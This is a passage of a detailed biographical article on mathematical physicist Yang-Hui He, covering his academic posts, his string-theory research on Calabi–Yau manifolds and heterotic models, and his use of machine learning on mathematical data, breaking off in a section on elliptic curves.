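# Yang-Hui He: a career from string theory to machine learning in mathematics

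## Education, academic posts and present role

Yang-Hui He is a mathematical physicist and a Fellow of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, a private research centre in Mayfair. He spent nearly two decades on the geometry of string theory. In 2017 he began feeding tables of geometric data to machine-learning programs to see what they could predict, which hardly anyone in pure mathematics was doing at the time. He has since applied the method to number theory, algebra and combinatorics. His essay *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes the habit as having "grown from an eccentricity into an industry". His career is worth studying mainly because it spans that whole change. He also makes strong public claims about what AI will do to mathematics, and knowing his record makes them easier to judge.

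### String theory, Calabi–Yau manifolds and neural networks

String theory is the proposal that particles are tiny vibrating strings, and that how a string vibrates determines which particle it is. In the best-studied versions, the equations only work in ten dimensions of space and time. We observe four, and the usual explanation is that the other six are curled up too small to see.

A Calabi–Yau manifold is a curved space on which one can measure distances so that a certain average of its curvature, the Ricci curvature, is zero at every point. The surface of a doughnut is the simplest case. A sphere curves too much one way, and a surface with two or more holes too much the other. Zero Ricci curvature is also Einstein's condition for empty space, which is why physicists took an interest. He (2026) recounts in a set of seminar slides, *AI-assisted Theoretical Discovery*, that Eugenio Calabi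 conjectured in the 1950s that such distances exist, Shing-Tung Yau proved it in 1977–78, and four physicists applied the spaces to string theory in 1985. A six-dimensional Calabi–Yau manifold can serve as the hidden dimensions, and its exact shape determines what the visible four-dimensional world looks like. In the Scientific American interview *Can AI make mathematics more human?*, He calls the search for the right version one of the greatest difficulties in the subject.

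A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers that learns from examples to predict an output from an input. The programmer gives it pairs, such as the description of a manifold and a property that mathematicians have already worked out. After each batch of answers, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. The programmer then tests the network on examples held back from training. Nobody programs any geometry into the network, so a good score is surprising and usually unexplained.

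### Degrees and posts

He went to school in Melbourne and Sydney and then to Princeton, according to the Australian Youth Orchestra. City St George's, the London university where he later held a chair, says he studied at Princeton from 1992 to 1996, earning a bachelor's degree in physics with highest honours and certificates in applied mathematics and in engineering. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, in its profile *Yang-Hui He*, also lists two Princeton awards, the Shenstone Prize and the Kusaka Memorial Prize.

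From October 1996 to July 1997 he took the Mathematical Tripos, Cambridge's degree course and examinations in mathematics, and passed with distinction. Graduates of other universities join the course for its final year, which is at master's level. City St George's describes his qualification as a certificate in one place and a master's degree in another.

He did his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from September 1997 to June 2002 under the string theorist Amihay Hanany. His thesis, whose title begins *On Algebraic Singularities, Finite Graphs and D-Brane Gauge Theories* (Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Yang-Hui He*), concerns the particle theories that arise where a hidden space has a sharp point. AYO also credits him with an MIT President's award for an outstanding thesis, but none of his university profiles lists it, so the evidence for it is weaker than for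 the Princeton prizes.

After MIT, He did postdoctoral work at the University of Pennsylvania in the group of Burt Ovrut, who was trying to derive the known particles from string theory. In October 2005 He moved to Merton College, Oxford, where he worked closely with Philip Candelas, one of the four physicists of 1985. He first held a FitzJames Fellowship, a college research post, and then an Advanced Fellowship from the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), the British funding agency for particle physics and astronomy. The STFC's advanced fellowships paid the salaries of researchers who did not yet have a permanent job.

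City, University of London (City St George's since a 2024 merger) hired him in 2010 as a Reader, an older British rank one step below professor. He was Professor of Mathematics there from September 2014 to September 2022 and has held an honorary post since. He has also kept his ties to Oxford. In Merton College's *Professor Yang-Hui He*, which he wrote himself, he says he remains a "recreational tutor in mathematics". City St George's lists him there as a tutor and "Quondam Socius", Latin for former fellow. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yang-Hui He*, from the physics department, also lists him as a Permanent Visitor.

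Since September 2010 he has also held a Chang-Jiang chair at Nankai University in Tianjin. The Chinese education ministry runs the Chang-Jiang scheme, and its "chair professor" posts go to scholars who work mainly abroad and visit for part of the year. City St George's also lists him as a Qian-Ren (Thousand Talents) Scholar, under a programme through which the Chinese government recruits researchers from overseas. He joined the London Institute in October 2021.

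Sources describe some of these posts differently. The London Institute still calls him a professor of mathematics at the University of London, and AYO lists a current professorship at City St George's. Both descriptions are out of date or, at best, imprecise. City St George's lists him as Honorary Visiting Professor, and the University of Oxford also describes the post as honorary. City's title is the one to use because the university should know its own appointments, although an old paragraph in its profile of him still says he is "currently Professor of Mathematics".

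The other conflict is about start dates. INSPIRE's *Yang-Hui He*, his entry in the main literature database for particle physics, puts his arrival at Nankai in 2011 and at Merton in 2017. The Merton date can't be right. By his own account he joined the college after Pennsylvania and left it for a professorship in London, so he was there well before 2017, and City's October 2005 fits. For Nankai the gap is only a year. An appointment in 2010 and a first working visit in 2011 would explain both dates, and City's has the small advantage of naming a month. (City's list is not beyond error either: it has him starting a consultancy in October 2106.)

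### The London Institute

The American physicist Thomas Fink founded the London Institute in 2011 as a place where researchers have no teaching duties. In his slides, Yang-Hui He describes it as the UK's only independent research institute for mathematics, modelled on the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It is independent in that it belongs to no university, so it receives no student fees and none of the core government grant that British universities get. It relies instead on research grants, sponsors and gifts. Since 2021 it has occupied rooms in the Royal Institution, the scientific society on Albemarle Street where Michael Faraday lived and worked.

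Funding is the obvious weak point of such an institute. In 2024 the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences spent £2.26 million and took in £907,000. In March 2026 it launched a campaign for a £60 million endowment, starting with a £20 million pledge from the entrepreneur Ben Delo, according to its news feed, *All updates*.

Most of He's recent activity falls under AI for mathematical discovery, one of the Institute's four research themes. In 2025 he, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College and others started London Lean Monthly, a series of meetings shared between Imperial, University College London and the Institute. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. In December 2025 the Institute co-hosted String Data, an annual conference on string theory and machine learning that He has helped to run since 2017. The company Nebius is backing a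 series at the Institute on AI for theory, and its teaching arm began a 14-week course there in February 2026 on using AI to generate and test conjectures.

His own papers from this period include work on both coding theory and particle physics. In one, which the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* accepted in January 2026, He and his coauthors use machine learning to find better error-correcting codes, which add extra symbols to a message so that a receiver can repair damage. A code's strength depends on the smallest number of symbols in which two valid messages differ. They trained a program to predict that number, then searched for codes that make it large. Other work describes the possible lowest-energy states of a supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model (the tested theory of the known particles), and is part of a project that He and several of the same collaborators began in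 the 2000s.

The most striking recent result is in differential geometry. *Positive Sectional Curvature on All Smooth 7-spheres* (He, Liu and Yau, 2026) shows that every smooth version of the seven-dimensional sphere can have positive sectional curvature, which means that every two-dimensional slice through every point bends like the surface of a ball. There are 28 versions, counting mirror images separately where they differ. One is the ordinary sphere, which has this curvature. The others, called exotic spheres, match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly, so calculus on an exotic sphere does not carry over to the ordinary one.

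Their method uses the fact that each of these spheres consists of two seven-dimensional disks joined along their edges, with a twist that determines which sphere results. They put a positively curved geometry on each disk and made the two edges agree under the twist. Earlier results were weaker. Karsten Grove and Wolfgang Ziller, for example, achieved only non-negative curvature, where some slices may be flat, and only for the family of seven-spheres that John Milnor had described.

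*Positive sectional curvature on the exotic 8-sphere and order-three homotopy 10-spheres* (2026), by another group, places the paper among several new constructions of positively curved spaces from the same months, and extends the programme to the exotic sphere in eight dimensions and two more in ten.

In October 2026 he spoke about the seven-spheres at the London Institute and discussed AI and mathematics on *The Economist*'s Babbage podcast. He remains a Fellow of the Institute, whose *All updates* lists no new post or prize for him from June to November 2026 or in the entries for January and February.

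### Books, journals, students and lectures

Two of the books he edited came from his connection with Nankai. He edited *Topology and Physics* (2019) with the Nankai theorist Mo-Lin Ge and C. N. Yang, who shared the 1957 Nobel Prize in Physics and whose work with Robert Mills underlies the modern theory of three of the four fundamental forces. Its contributors include Michael Atiyah, Roger Penrose and Edward Witten. Ge and He then edited *Dialogues Between Physics and Mathematics* (2022) for Yang's hundredth birthday. He also wrote a textbook, *The Calabi–Yau Landscape* (2021), and was the sole editor of *Machine Learning in Pure Mathematics and Theoretical Physics* (2023), a collection of essays on the field he moved into.

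He is editor-in-chief of two journals. The *International Journal of Data Science in the Mathematical Sciences* published its first volume in 2023, including three of his own papers. The open-access publisher MDPI started the other, *Geometry*, in 2024. The journal's announcement, *Prof. Dr. Yang-Hui He Appointed Editor-in-Chief of Geometry*, also names him as president of STEMM Global, a scientific society. City St George's lists him as a director and trustee of the society.

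That announcement credits him with over 200 scientific publications, and AYO with more than 200 journal papers. The second figure looks too high. City St George's lists 196 journal articles, but about twenty titles appear twice, and one from 1999 appears three times. The list also includes a study of bone cement in rabbits and a calculation for the Large Hadron Collider by three other physicists, neither of which is his. Three more papers, on heart surgery, date from his undergraduate years and name a "Y.-H. He" who may or may not be the same person.

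Without all these, the count is about 170. Rankless' *Yang-Hui He*, which uses OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, lists a similar 171 papers, with about 5,000 citations. The thirty or so books, chapters, conference papers and working papers on City's list bring the total to around 200. So the figure is reasonable for everything he has published but too high for journal articles alone.

The Mathematics Genealogy Project records three doctoral students for He: Nessi Benishti (Oxford, 2011), Chuang Sun (Oxford, 2016) and Edward Hirst (City, 2023). There may be others, since the project depends on people sending in names. In his 2026 slides, He thanks fifteen students he has worked with since 2017, including Hirst, but doesn't say which were doctoral students. Several of them, particularly Jiakang Bao and Elli Heyes, have repeatedly coauthored machine-learning papers with him.

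He often lectures to the public, and two of his invitations carry some prestige. In February 2023 he gave a Friday Evening Discourse at the Royal Institution on how geometry created modern physics, part of a series that Faraday began in 1825. In December 2024 he gave the Statutory Public Lecture of the Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies, which AYO traces to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger and the Irish leader Éamon de Valera in 1940.

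## String theory research and its main collaborators, 1999–2016

String theory allows many shapes for the six hidden dimensions, and He and his collaborators treated choosing among them as a search problem. They built large families of geometries, used computers to work out which particles each one gives, and kept those whose particles resembled the ones we observe. Physicists disagree about whether such a search could ever find the shape that describes our universe.

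### Counting generations

The easiest thing to check is the number of generations. Matter in the Standard Model comes in three. The first contains the electron, its neutrino and the up and down quarks, and the other two are heavier copies. A six-dimensional Calabi–Yau manifold has two Hodge numbers, h11 and h21, which count the independent ways it can change size and shape. In the simplest models of the heterotic string, a version of string theory with enough built-in symmetry to contain all the known forces, the number of generations is half the size of the Euler number

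χ = 2(h11 − h21).

The quintic manifold, the solution set of a single equation of degree five, has h11 = 1 and h21 = 101. So χ = 2(1 − 101) = −200, and a universe with this geometry would have 100 generations. Three generations require χ = ±6.

One way to reduce the number of generations is to divide the manifold by a symmetry, treating points that the symmetry exchanges as a single point. If the symmetry leaves no point fixed, this divides χ by the size of the symmetry group. Dividing the quintic by a group of size five gives Hodge numbers (1, 21) and 20 generations. A group of size 25 gives (1, 5) and four generations. No group gives three, because 200 is not a multiple of 6. In the 1980s, Gang Tian and Shing-Tung Yau obtained three generations from a different manifold, with χ = −18 and a symmetry group of size three.

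### The argument over searching

*Triadophilia* (Candelas, de la Ossa and colleagues, 2007), which Yang-Hui He co-wrote, points out that mathematicians can't simply build a manifold with specified properties. They have to construct large classes of manifolds and then search through them.

The best argument for searching is that the physical requirements are severe. For example, most heterotic models need a manifold with loops that cannot shrink to a point, because fields wound around those loops break the original large symmetry down to the forces we observe. Victor Batyrev and Maximilian Kreuzer searched the largest list of Calabi–Yau manifolds, which has almost 500 million entries, and found 16 with such loops. Their method detects only some kinds of symmetry, and it misses the quintic divided by a symmetry group of order 25. If a few more requirements rule out as large a share of manifolds,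 the size of the starting list matters much less.

The opposing argument starts from the string landscape, the set of possible universes that string theory allows. A model must specify both the shape of the hidden dimensions and the fields on them, and a common estimate of the number of possibilities is 10^500. Peter Woit (2008), in *This Week's Hype*, a post on his Columbia University blog, complained that the *Triadophilia* group ignored the energy of empty space, which in their models would be wrong by more than 100 orders of magnitude. He conceded that anyone who sets that problem aside can also set aside the huge number of possibilities, as most model-builders had done until shortly before. But the search is then for a universe that matches ours in its particles but not in its measured energy of empty space, which would be badly wrong.

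If many geometries give the known particles, finding one of them is no evidence that it is the geometry of our universe, and no experiment so far can tell them apart. Already in his thesis, *On Algebraic Singularities, Finite Graphs and D-Brane Gauge Theories*, he wrote that string theory lacked both the experimental verification to count as physics and the rigorous formulation to count as mathematics.

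### Quivers and toric duality, with Hanany and Feng

His doctoral work was about deriving particle theories from geometry by a fixed procedure. A D-brane is a surface on which strings can end. At low energy the attached strings behave like particles moving on the surface, so every D-brane has a corresponding particle theory. When the D-brane is at a singular point of the surrounding space, such as the tip of a cone, that theory splits into several parts, each with its own symmetry group.

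Physicists draw the result as a graph called a quiver. Each dot is a symmetry group, and each arrow is a particle that carries charge under the two groups it joins. A separate formula, the superpotential, describes how the particles interact. For one of the simplest singularities, ordinary six-dimensional space divided by a group of three rotations, the quiver is a triangle with three arrows along each side. Physicists can check the theory by solving for its lowest-energy states. These correspond to the places the brane can sit, so they should give back the original space.

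That calculation, from quiver to space, was standard by 2000. Feng, Hanany and He gave an algorithm for the reverse direction in *D-Brane Gauge Theories from Toric Singularities and Toric Duality* (2000). It covers toric singularities, the ones that a diagram of grid points describes completely. They fitted the diagram inside a larger one whose quiver they already knew, removed the extra points, and tracked how each removal changed the particles. As a test, they reduced a large diagram to the triangle example and recovered its nine arrows.

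However, the same singularity could give several theories, some of which might not describe any real D-brane. In 2001 Feng, Hanany and He found a clearer example of this problem. For the cone over the zeroth Hirzebruch surface, which is the product of two spheres, their method gave a quiver with twelve arrows, while another group's paper had one with eight. In *Phase Structure of D-brane Gauge Theories and Toric Duality*, they showed that both quivers were legitimate. Changing the grid coordinates alters the diagram but not the space, and the altered diagram sits differently inside the larger one, which gives a different theory. They called the relationship between such theories toric duality.

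The physical meaning of toric duality became clearer later that year, when Angel Uranga joined them. In *Toric Duality as Seiberg Duality and Brane Diamonds*, Feng, Hanany and colleagues proposed that it was a case of Seiberg duality, in which two theories that differ at high energies become the same at low energies. For example, a theory with five kinds of colour charge and eight kinds of quark matches one with three colours, eight quarks and some extra particles. The team checked every pair of toric duals then known, and used the rules of Seiberg duality to find three theories that their algorithm had missed. This was good evidence for the conjecture, but not a proof. The proposal depends less on string theory being true than the rest of He's physics does, since it relates families of particle theories to each other whether or not any of them describes nature.

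### The heterotic Standard Model, with Braun, Ovrut and Pantev

The work at Pennsylvania aimed to reproduce the actual list of known particles. The heterotic string has two copies of a large symmetry group, E8. One supplies the visible particles, and the other supplies a hidden sector that affects them mainly through gravity.

A model of this kind needs both a manifold and a vector bundle, which describes the force fields spread over the hidden dimensions. The formula with χ applies only to the simplest choice of bundle. In general, the number of generations is half the size of c3, an integer determined by the bundle. The manifold that the Pennsylvania group used has h11 = h21 = 3, so χ = 0 and the simple formula would give no generations.

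In *A Heterotic Standard Model* (2005), Braun, He and colleagues broke the symmetry in two stages. Their bundle first reduces E8 to a smaller group, Spin(10), which is attractive because its symmetry relates particles in sets of 16, and one generation of matter plus a right-handed neutrino exactly fills one set. Fields wound around the manifold's loops then reduce Spin(10) to the symmetries of the Standard Model and one more. The manifold is a larger space divided by a group with nine elements, and this division reduces the number of sets from 27 to three.

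The result had three generations and no unwanted matter in the visible sector, but two pairs of Higgs particles. The group was aiming for the minimal supersymmetric Standard Model (MSSM), which gives every known particle a heavier partner and needs only one Higgs pair. They said they had searched extensively and found no example with one pair. In a longer paper a month later, *A Standard Model from the E8 x E8 Heterotic Superstring* (2005), they described their visible bundle as unique in its class.

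By December they had a better model. The construction depends on nine special points, and in the earlier work they had put all nine on one of two surfaces. Putting three on one and six on the other left a single Higgs pair. Braun, He and colleagues wrote in *The Exact MSSM Spectrum from String Theory*, published in a journal in 2006, that they had overlooked this option. The first search was thorough within its class but missed the model they wanted because nobody had thought to vary one choice, which should worry anyone who relies on a negative search result.

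The "exact" in the title refers to the list of matter particles. The model has an additional force, tied to the difference between the numbers of quarks and leptons, which would have to disappear at high energy. It also has 19 moduli, which are unobserved massless fields that set the size and shape of the geometry. The paper shows that the couplings that give particles mass are not all zero, but doesn't calculate the masses. It also assumes that a suitable hidden sector exists without constructing one.

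The hidden sector became the main technical objection to these models. A bundle must be "stable" for its field equations to have a supersymmetric solution, and its stability can depend on the sizes of the manifold's parts. Gómez, Lukic and Sols, in *Constraining the Kähler Moduli in the Heterotic Standard Model* (2005), found that the first model's visible bundle is stable only for a small range of sizes and that its hidden bundle is never stable. In *Stability of the Minimal Heterotic Standard Model Bundle* (2006), Braun, He and Ovrut proved that the improved model's visible bundle is stable. They still had no hidden bundle and had shown only that one necessary condition for it could hold. *Supersymmetric Hidden Sectors for Heterotic Standard Models* (2013) gave explicit examples of hidden bundles for the improved model, one of which also fixes two of the three moduli that control the manifold's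 size.

A rival model from Braun and colleagues' own university appeared one day before theirs. Bouchard and Donagi, in *An SU(5) Heterotic Standard Model* (2005), used a different bundle and obtained the MSSM particles without the additional force. Their model has zero, one or two Higgs pairs, depending on the details of the geometry. Braun and colleagues replied in a footnote that Bouchard and Donagi's model has a single pair only for special choices, while their own has a single pair in the general case. Neither model has experimental support. Both contain supersymmetric partner particles, which the Large Hadron Collider hasn't found, though it could not have detected them if they are heavy enough.

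### Triadophilia, with Candelas

The title of the 2007 paper, published in a journal in 2008, is mock Greek for a love of threeness. Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, He and Balázs Szendrői plotted the Hodge numbers of all the Calabi–Yau manifolds they knew of, with χ on the horizontal axis and h11 + h21 on the vertical axis. The plot is almost solid in the middle but nearly empty at the bottom tip. Not counting mirror partners, which have the two Hodge numbers swapped, only 16 pairs add up to 22 or less. Two of those pairs belong to three-generation models, the Tian–Yau manifold at (6, 9) and the Pennsylvania manifold at (3, 3).

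The two manifolds are also closely related. Pinching the Tian–Yau manifold until it becomes mildly singular, then opening it up in a different way, gives a new manifold. Dividing this by a group of order three gives the Pennsylvania manifold. Candelas and colleagues speculated that the universe might move through such transitions and "trickle down" to the tip. The bundle would have to survive the transition too. They showed that the Pennsylvania bundle meets a necessary condition for this, but could not show that it survives.

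*New Scientist* reported the idea in January 2008, and the string theorists Joseph Polchinski and Andrew Strominger praised it. Woit objected that the paper considered only the topology of the manifolds and assumed an unknown mechanism that favours small Hodge numbers. The string theorist Michael Duff found the observations sound and interesting, but he too noted that the paper does not explain the selection.

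The paper's data partly support the critics. The big list contains manifolds with χ = ±6 at 104 values of the smaller Hodge number, from 13 to 128, so three generations don't require a place near the tip. However, those manifolds lack the loops that the models need, and manifolds with such loops do tend to lie lower down. The tip has also filled in somewhat. *Calabi-Yau Threefolds With Small Hodge Numbers* (2016) cites several later constructions, including one by Braun with Hodge numbers (1, 1), lower than anything on the 2007 plot. The (3, 3) manifold is still near the bottom, as the authors had predicted, but its striking position is weak evidence because they had no mechanism to explain it.

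### Algorithmic scans, with Lukas, Gray and Anderson

The Pennsylvania models took years of handwork on one manifold. Lara Anderson, He and Andre Lukas tried to automate this work, starting with *Heterotic Compactification, An Algorithmic Approach* (2007), in which they classified bundles called monads and used computer algebra to find the particles. A monad builds a complicated bundle from two collections of line bundles, the simplest kind, and a map from the first collection to the second. The new bundle is the part of the first collection that the map sends to zero. Integers label each line bundle, so a computer can enumerate the possibilities. Anderson made this method the basis of a systematic programme in her thesis, *Heterotic and M-theory Compactifications for String Phenomenology* (2008).

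A small scan in *Triadophilia* shows how it works. The scan uses the bicubic manifold, whose line bundles are labelled by pairs (a, b). One of the four candidates the computer found has three copies of (0, 1) and six of (1, 1) in the first collection, and four of (1, 2) and one of (2, 1) in the second. Both collections add up to (6, 9), as the physics requires. On this manifold, c3 is three times the difference between the two collections' totals of ab(a + b). The first total is 6 × 2 = 12 and the second is 5 × 6 = 30, so c3 = 3 × (12 − 30) = −54. Dividing by a symmetry group with nine elements gives −6, and half its absolute value is the number of generations, three. A computer can do this for thousands of bundles, but checking stability and making sure that the bundle survives the division are slow.

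With James Gray, the group then examined about 7,000 monads of one type. Ninety-one looked promising, but none gave exactly the right particles after the final symmetry breaking. The group could therefore rule out the whole type, which it could not have done by working on single models by hand. It also found a working model outside that type.

*Two Hundred Heterotic Standard Models on Smooth Calabi-Yau Threefolds* (2011), which Anderson, Gray and Lukas wrote with Eran Palti and without He, presented two hundred realistic models, answering the complaint that string theorists could barely produce one. But it also greatly weakened an argument that Braun and colleagues had made in January 2005, that their solutions might matter because they were rare. A model with the right particles also still needed its moduli fixed. *The Atiyah Class and Complex Structure Stabilization in Heterotic Calabi-Yau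 Compactifications* (2011) proposes using the hidden sector to fix the moduli that control shape, because doing everything with one bundle might be too hard.

### The databases

All of this relied on lists of manifolds that other people had compiled. Candelas and others made the first big one in the late 1980s. It contains almost 8,000 complete intersection Calabi–Yau manifolds, or CICYs, each the common solution set of several polynomial equations. A small grid of integers specifies each manifold by giving the degrees of its equations. The grid for the space that Tian and Yau started from has two rows, 1 3 0 and 1 0 3. The CICY list has only 264 different pairs of Hodge numbers, and an early search of it for χ = −6 found nothing beyond the examples that had inspired it. *Triadophilia* calls this a cautionary tale about a seemingly large class that turns out to be rather special.

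Kreuzer and Harald Skarke produced the much larger list around 2000. They found all 473,800,776 reflexive polyhedra in four dimensions. These are shapes with corners at grid points, and each gives at least one family of Calabi–Yau manifolds. The list yields about 30,000 pairs of Hodge numbers. Manifolds with different Hodge numbers are distinct, but those with the same Hodge numbers may also be distinct, so when *Triadophilia* appeared nobody knew whether the list held 30,000 distinct manifolds or hundreds of millions.

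Ross Altman, Gray, He, Vishnu Jejjala and Brent Nelson made part of this list usable for physics in *A Calabi-Yau Database* (2014). A polyhedron describes a singular space around the manifold, and this space can sometimes be smoothed in several ways, each giving a different manifold. The team worked out the smoothings as far as computing power allowed. For each manifold they recorded the Hodge numbers, the intersection numbers (how its internal surfaces meet) and the range of sizes it can take, and they put the data online. Physicists wanted the data for building models, but it was also in the form required for a neural network.

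## The turn to machine learning in 2017 and what it found

By 2017, He's doctoral students and postdocs were leaving for jobs in machine learning, and he felt he should at least understand the subject. He told Scientific American that he took an online course at night. The software package Mathematica had just added a framework for neural networks, which was barely documented and primitive by today's standards. He tried it on tables of Calabi–Yau manifolds without much hope, and it predicted some of their properties surprisingly well.

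He has since argued that a neural network can learn mathematical structure from exact data, and that mathematicians can use that structure to form new conjectures. In his essay *Mathematics* (2025), He calls such data "Platonic", a term he takes from other researchers. A table of Hodge numbers has no measurement error, and its entries are whole numbers, so a prediction is either right or wrong. Testing whether networks could predict such numbers was easy, but it took five years to get a good conjecture out of the method, and that conjecture came from number theory.

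### A manifold as an image

He posted his first results on 8 June 2017 as *Deep-Learning the Landscape*, and *Physics Letters B* published them that October as *Machine-learning the string landscape* (2017). The main idea is easiest to see in an example from He's 2026 slides. This grid, in which every digit is a separate entry, describes one of the complete intersection manifolds (CICYs) in the list from the 1980s:

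```
11000000
10100000
00010100
00001010
00000020
01100001
10000110
00011001
```

Each row represents a space with its own coordinates, each column represents an equation, and each entry is the degree of that equation in those coordinates. The dimension of each space is the sum of its row minus one. Five rows add up to 2 and three add up to 3, so the total dimension is 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 11. The eight equations reduce this to three. These are complex dimensions, each equal to two ordinary ones, so the manifold has the required six dimensions. Its second Hodge number, h21, is 22.

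The usual way to get 22 is to write down a long chain of linked vector spaces, work out the sizes of most of them, and deduce the missing size from the maps between them. In general there is no simple formula. He ignored the meaning of the grid and treated it as a small picture, with each entry as a pixel and the Hodge number as the label. Programs that read handwritten digits also learn from labelled pictures.

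The list has 7,890 grids. He trained a simple network on 5,000 of them to predict the first Hodge number, h11, and it got 77% of the whole list right. But the whole list includes the 5,000 training examples. Bull, He and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning CICY Threefolds*, pointed out that if the network had learned its training examples perfectly, all 1,808 errors fell among the 2,890 manifolds it had not seen, and its real accuracy was about 37%. (They also describe the 2017 task as only telling large Hodge numbers from small ones. That is hard to square with 37%, which would be worse than tossing a coin.)

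For 4,874 of the manifolds, or 62%, h11 equals the number of rows in the grid, as mathematicians already knew. Counting rows would therefore have been more accurate on new manifolds than the 2017 network, which scored 37%.

Better networks soon overtook it. With the same amount of training data, Bull and colleagues reached 81%, and their best score was 88%. Erbin and Finotello (2020), in *Inception Neural Network for Complete Intersection Calabi-Yau 3-folds*, reached 97% after training on only 30% of the list, and 99% with 80% of it. The image analogy had been a good start, but their network partly gives it up. It scans whole rows and columns in parallel, which suits a grid whose rows are spaces and whose columns are equations. When they replaced these strips with the small square windows standard for photographs, the network did worse than a plainer one.

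The other Hodge number, h21, is much harder to predict. In *Machine learning for complete intersection Calabi-Yau manifolds* (2020), Erbin and Finotello reached only 50% accuracy, against 16% for a simple network. Their best score had risen to 53% by 2023, when they called the problem still open in *Deep learning complete intersection Calabi-Yau manifolds*. In practice this matters little, because the Euler number χ has a simple formula and h21 = h11 − χ/2. But the difficulty of predicting h21 makes it an odd choice of example for the slides.

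In a more worrying test from the 2023 paper, Erbin and Finotello trained a network only on manifolds with h11 of 5 or less, about a fifth of the usual training data. It predicted h11 correctly just 4% of the time. With a cut-off of 8, it reached 81%. A formula would work for any h11, so what these networks learn is closer to very good interpolation between known cases.

The results for eight-dimensional manifolds are similar. In *Machine Learning Calabi-Yau Four-folds*, He and Lukas (2020) predicted two of their Hodge numbers, h11 with 96% accuracy but h31 with only 27%. A later network by Erbin, Finotello and others reached 96% for h31 as well.

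### Prediction and explanation

The obvious objection is that a prediction without an explanation isn't mathematics. A network that outputs 22 doesn't explain why the answer is 22, and a mathematician who needs certainty still has to do the calculation. *Machine Learning for Calabi–Yau Geometry and Heterotic Compactification* (2026), a review, recommends these networks for fast screening but says they do not replace exact verification.

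He largely accepts the objection. In *Mathematics* he calls a network that extrapolates "without understanding the underlying mathematics" useless as a discovery. He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, also concede that the patterns in his 2017 paper are hard to turn into a precise conjecture. There is some evidence that predictions can lead to exact results in geometry. The 2026 review cites studies in which researchers used a network's predictions to find new exact formulas, for instance for counting the solutions attached to line bundles. But the 2017 paper alone supports only the weaker half of his claim, that networks can learn to predict this kind of data.

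### The claim to be first

In *Mathematics*, He describes the experiments in his 2017 paper as "the first AI-assisted mathematical experiments". This claim is too broad because, as he notes in the same paragraph, programs that generate conjectures in combinatorics date from the late 1980s. His slides exclude these programs as "no AI yet", but whether they count depends on how AI is defined.

Other researchers also turned to machine learning in 2017. Fabian Ruehle used neural networks to explore the string landscape, Daniel Krefl and Rak-Kyeong Seong applied machine learning to the volumes of Calabi–Yau spaces, and Jonathan Carifio, James Halverson, Dmitri Krioukov and Brent Nelson published *Machine Learning in the String Landscape*. He cites all three papers. His preprint appeared earlier in June than Ruehle's and before the July paper by Carifio and colleagues. He told Scientific American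 that other groups took up similar ideas shortly after he published. That may be true of later work, but papers that appeared within weeks of his were almost certainly under way already.

The narrower claim that he was the first to predict cohomology dimensions with machine learning does hold up. These dimensions are whole numbers that include the Hodge numbers. In *Deep multi-task mining Calabi-Yau four-folds*, Erbin, Finotello and colleagues (2021) credit him with the first such paper, and they had no reason to be generous, since they were competitors who had beaten his scores.

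He also did more than most to spread the method. He put his textbook *The Calabi-Yau Landscape* online in 2018 and published it in 2021. It covers the definition of these manifolds, their use in physics, and how to train neural networks on the databases. He describes himself in those years as a travelling salesman who went from field to field asking mathematicians whether they had data. His slides list the people who said yes. Several were old string-theory colleagues, including Andre Lukas, Vishnu Jejjala, Brent Nelson and Burt Ovrut. He also worked with new collaborators, including Minhyong Kim on algebraic structures, Alexander Kasprzyk and Johannes Hofscheier on combinatorics, and Shing-Tung Yau on networks of points and lines.

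### A test on number sequences

If the method works on exact data in general, it should be of some use with whole numbers. His slides describe a simple test he set up in 2017. He wrote a property of the numbers as a string of ones and zeros, gave a program 100 consecutive entries, and had it predict the next one. He used 50,000 such samples and tried several standard methods, including a small neural network, and most gave similar results.

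He reports precision, which is the share of the program's "yes" answers that are right, and a correlation, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing.

| Property | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of three | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prime (equal numbers of primes and non-primes) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Even or odd number of prime factors | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Multiples of three are easy, since every third entry is a one. The score for primes is less impressive than it looks, because his example strings cover only odd numbers. Multiples of 3 and 5 recur among these at regular intervals, so a program can learn to rule them out. For odd numbers below 100,000, that alone gives a correlation of about 0.6, though with a lower precision of 0.7. The program may have learned little more than the first steps of the sieve of Eratosthenes.

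In the last row, the programs did no better than guessing. The property is whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors, counted with repeats. That rule is short and exact, but over short stretches the resulting string looks like coin tosses. A program can learn a rule only if the rule produces a detectable pattern in the form of data the program receives. The task would be trivial for a program given each number's factors.

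### Murmurations

He ran into the same problem with elliptic curves, which are cubic equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Number theorists want to find the solutions that are fractions or whole numbers. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions of infinite order among them. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many such solutions, and a curve of any higher rank has infinitely many. No known method is proven to find the rank of every curve. In 2019 He, Laura Alessandretti and Andrea Baronchelli gave programs the coefficients a and b, but these were useless for predicting the rank and related quantities.

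In August 2020, Yang-Hui He expressed his pessimism in an online talk at the University of Nottingham. According to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024), Thomas Oliver, now a mathematician at the University of Westminster, was in the audience. Oliver and Kyu-Hwan Lee of the University of Connecticut suggested different inputs.

Their suggestion was to count solutions in clock arithmetic. For a prime p, one keeps only remainders after division by p and counts the pairs (x, y) that satisfy the equation. A typical curve has about p solutions, and the number a_p is the shortfall:

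a_p = p − (number of solutions modulo p).

For example, the curve y² + y = x³ − x, which a change of variables puts into the standard form, has 16 solutions modulo 11, so a_11 = 11 − 16 = −5. The numbers a_p are easy to compute. In the 1960s, after experiments on an early computer, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer conjectured that they determine the rank. Roughly speaking, curves of higher rank should have more solutions modulo p, and so more negative values of a_p.

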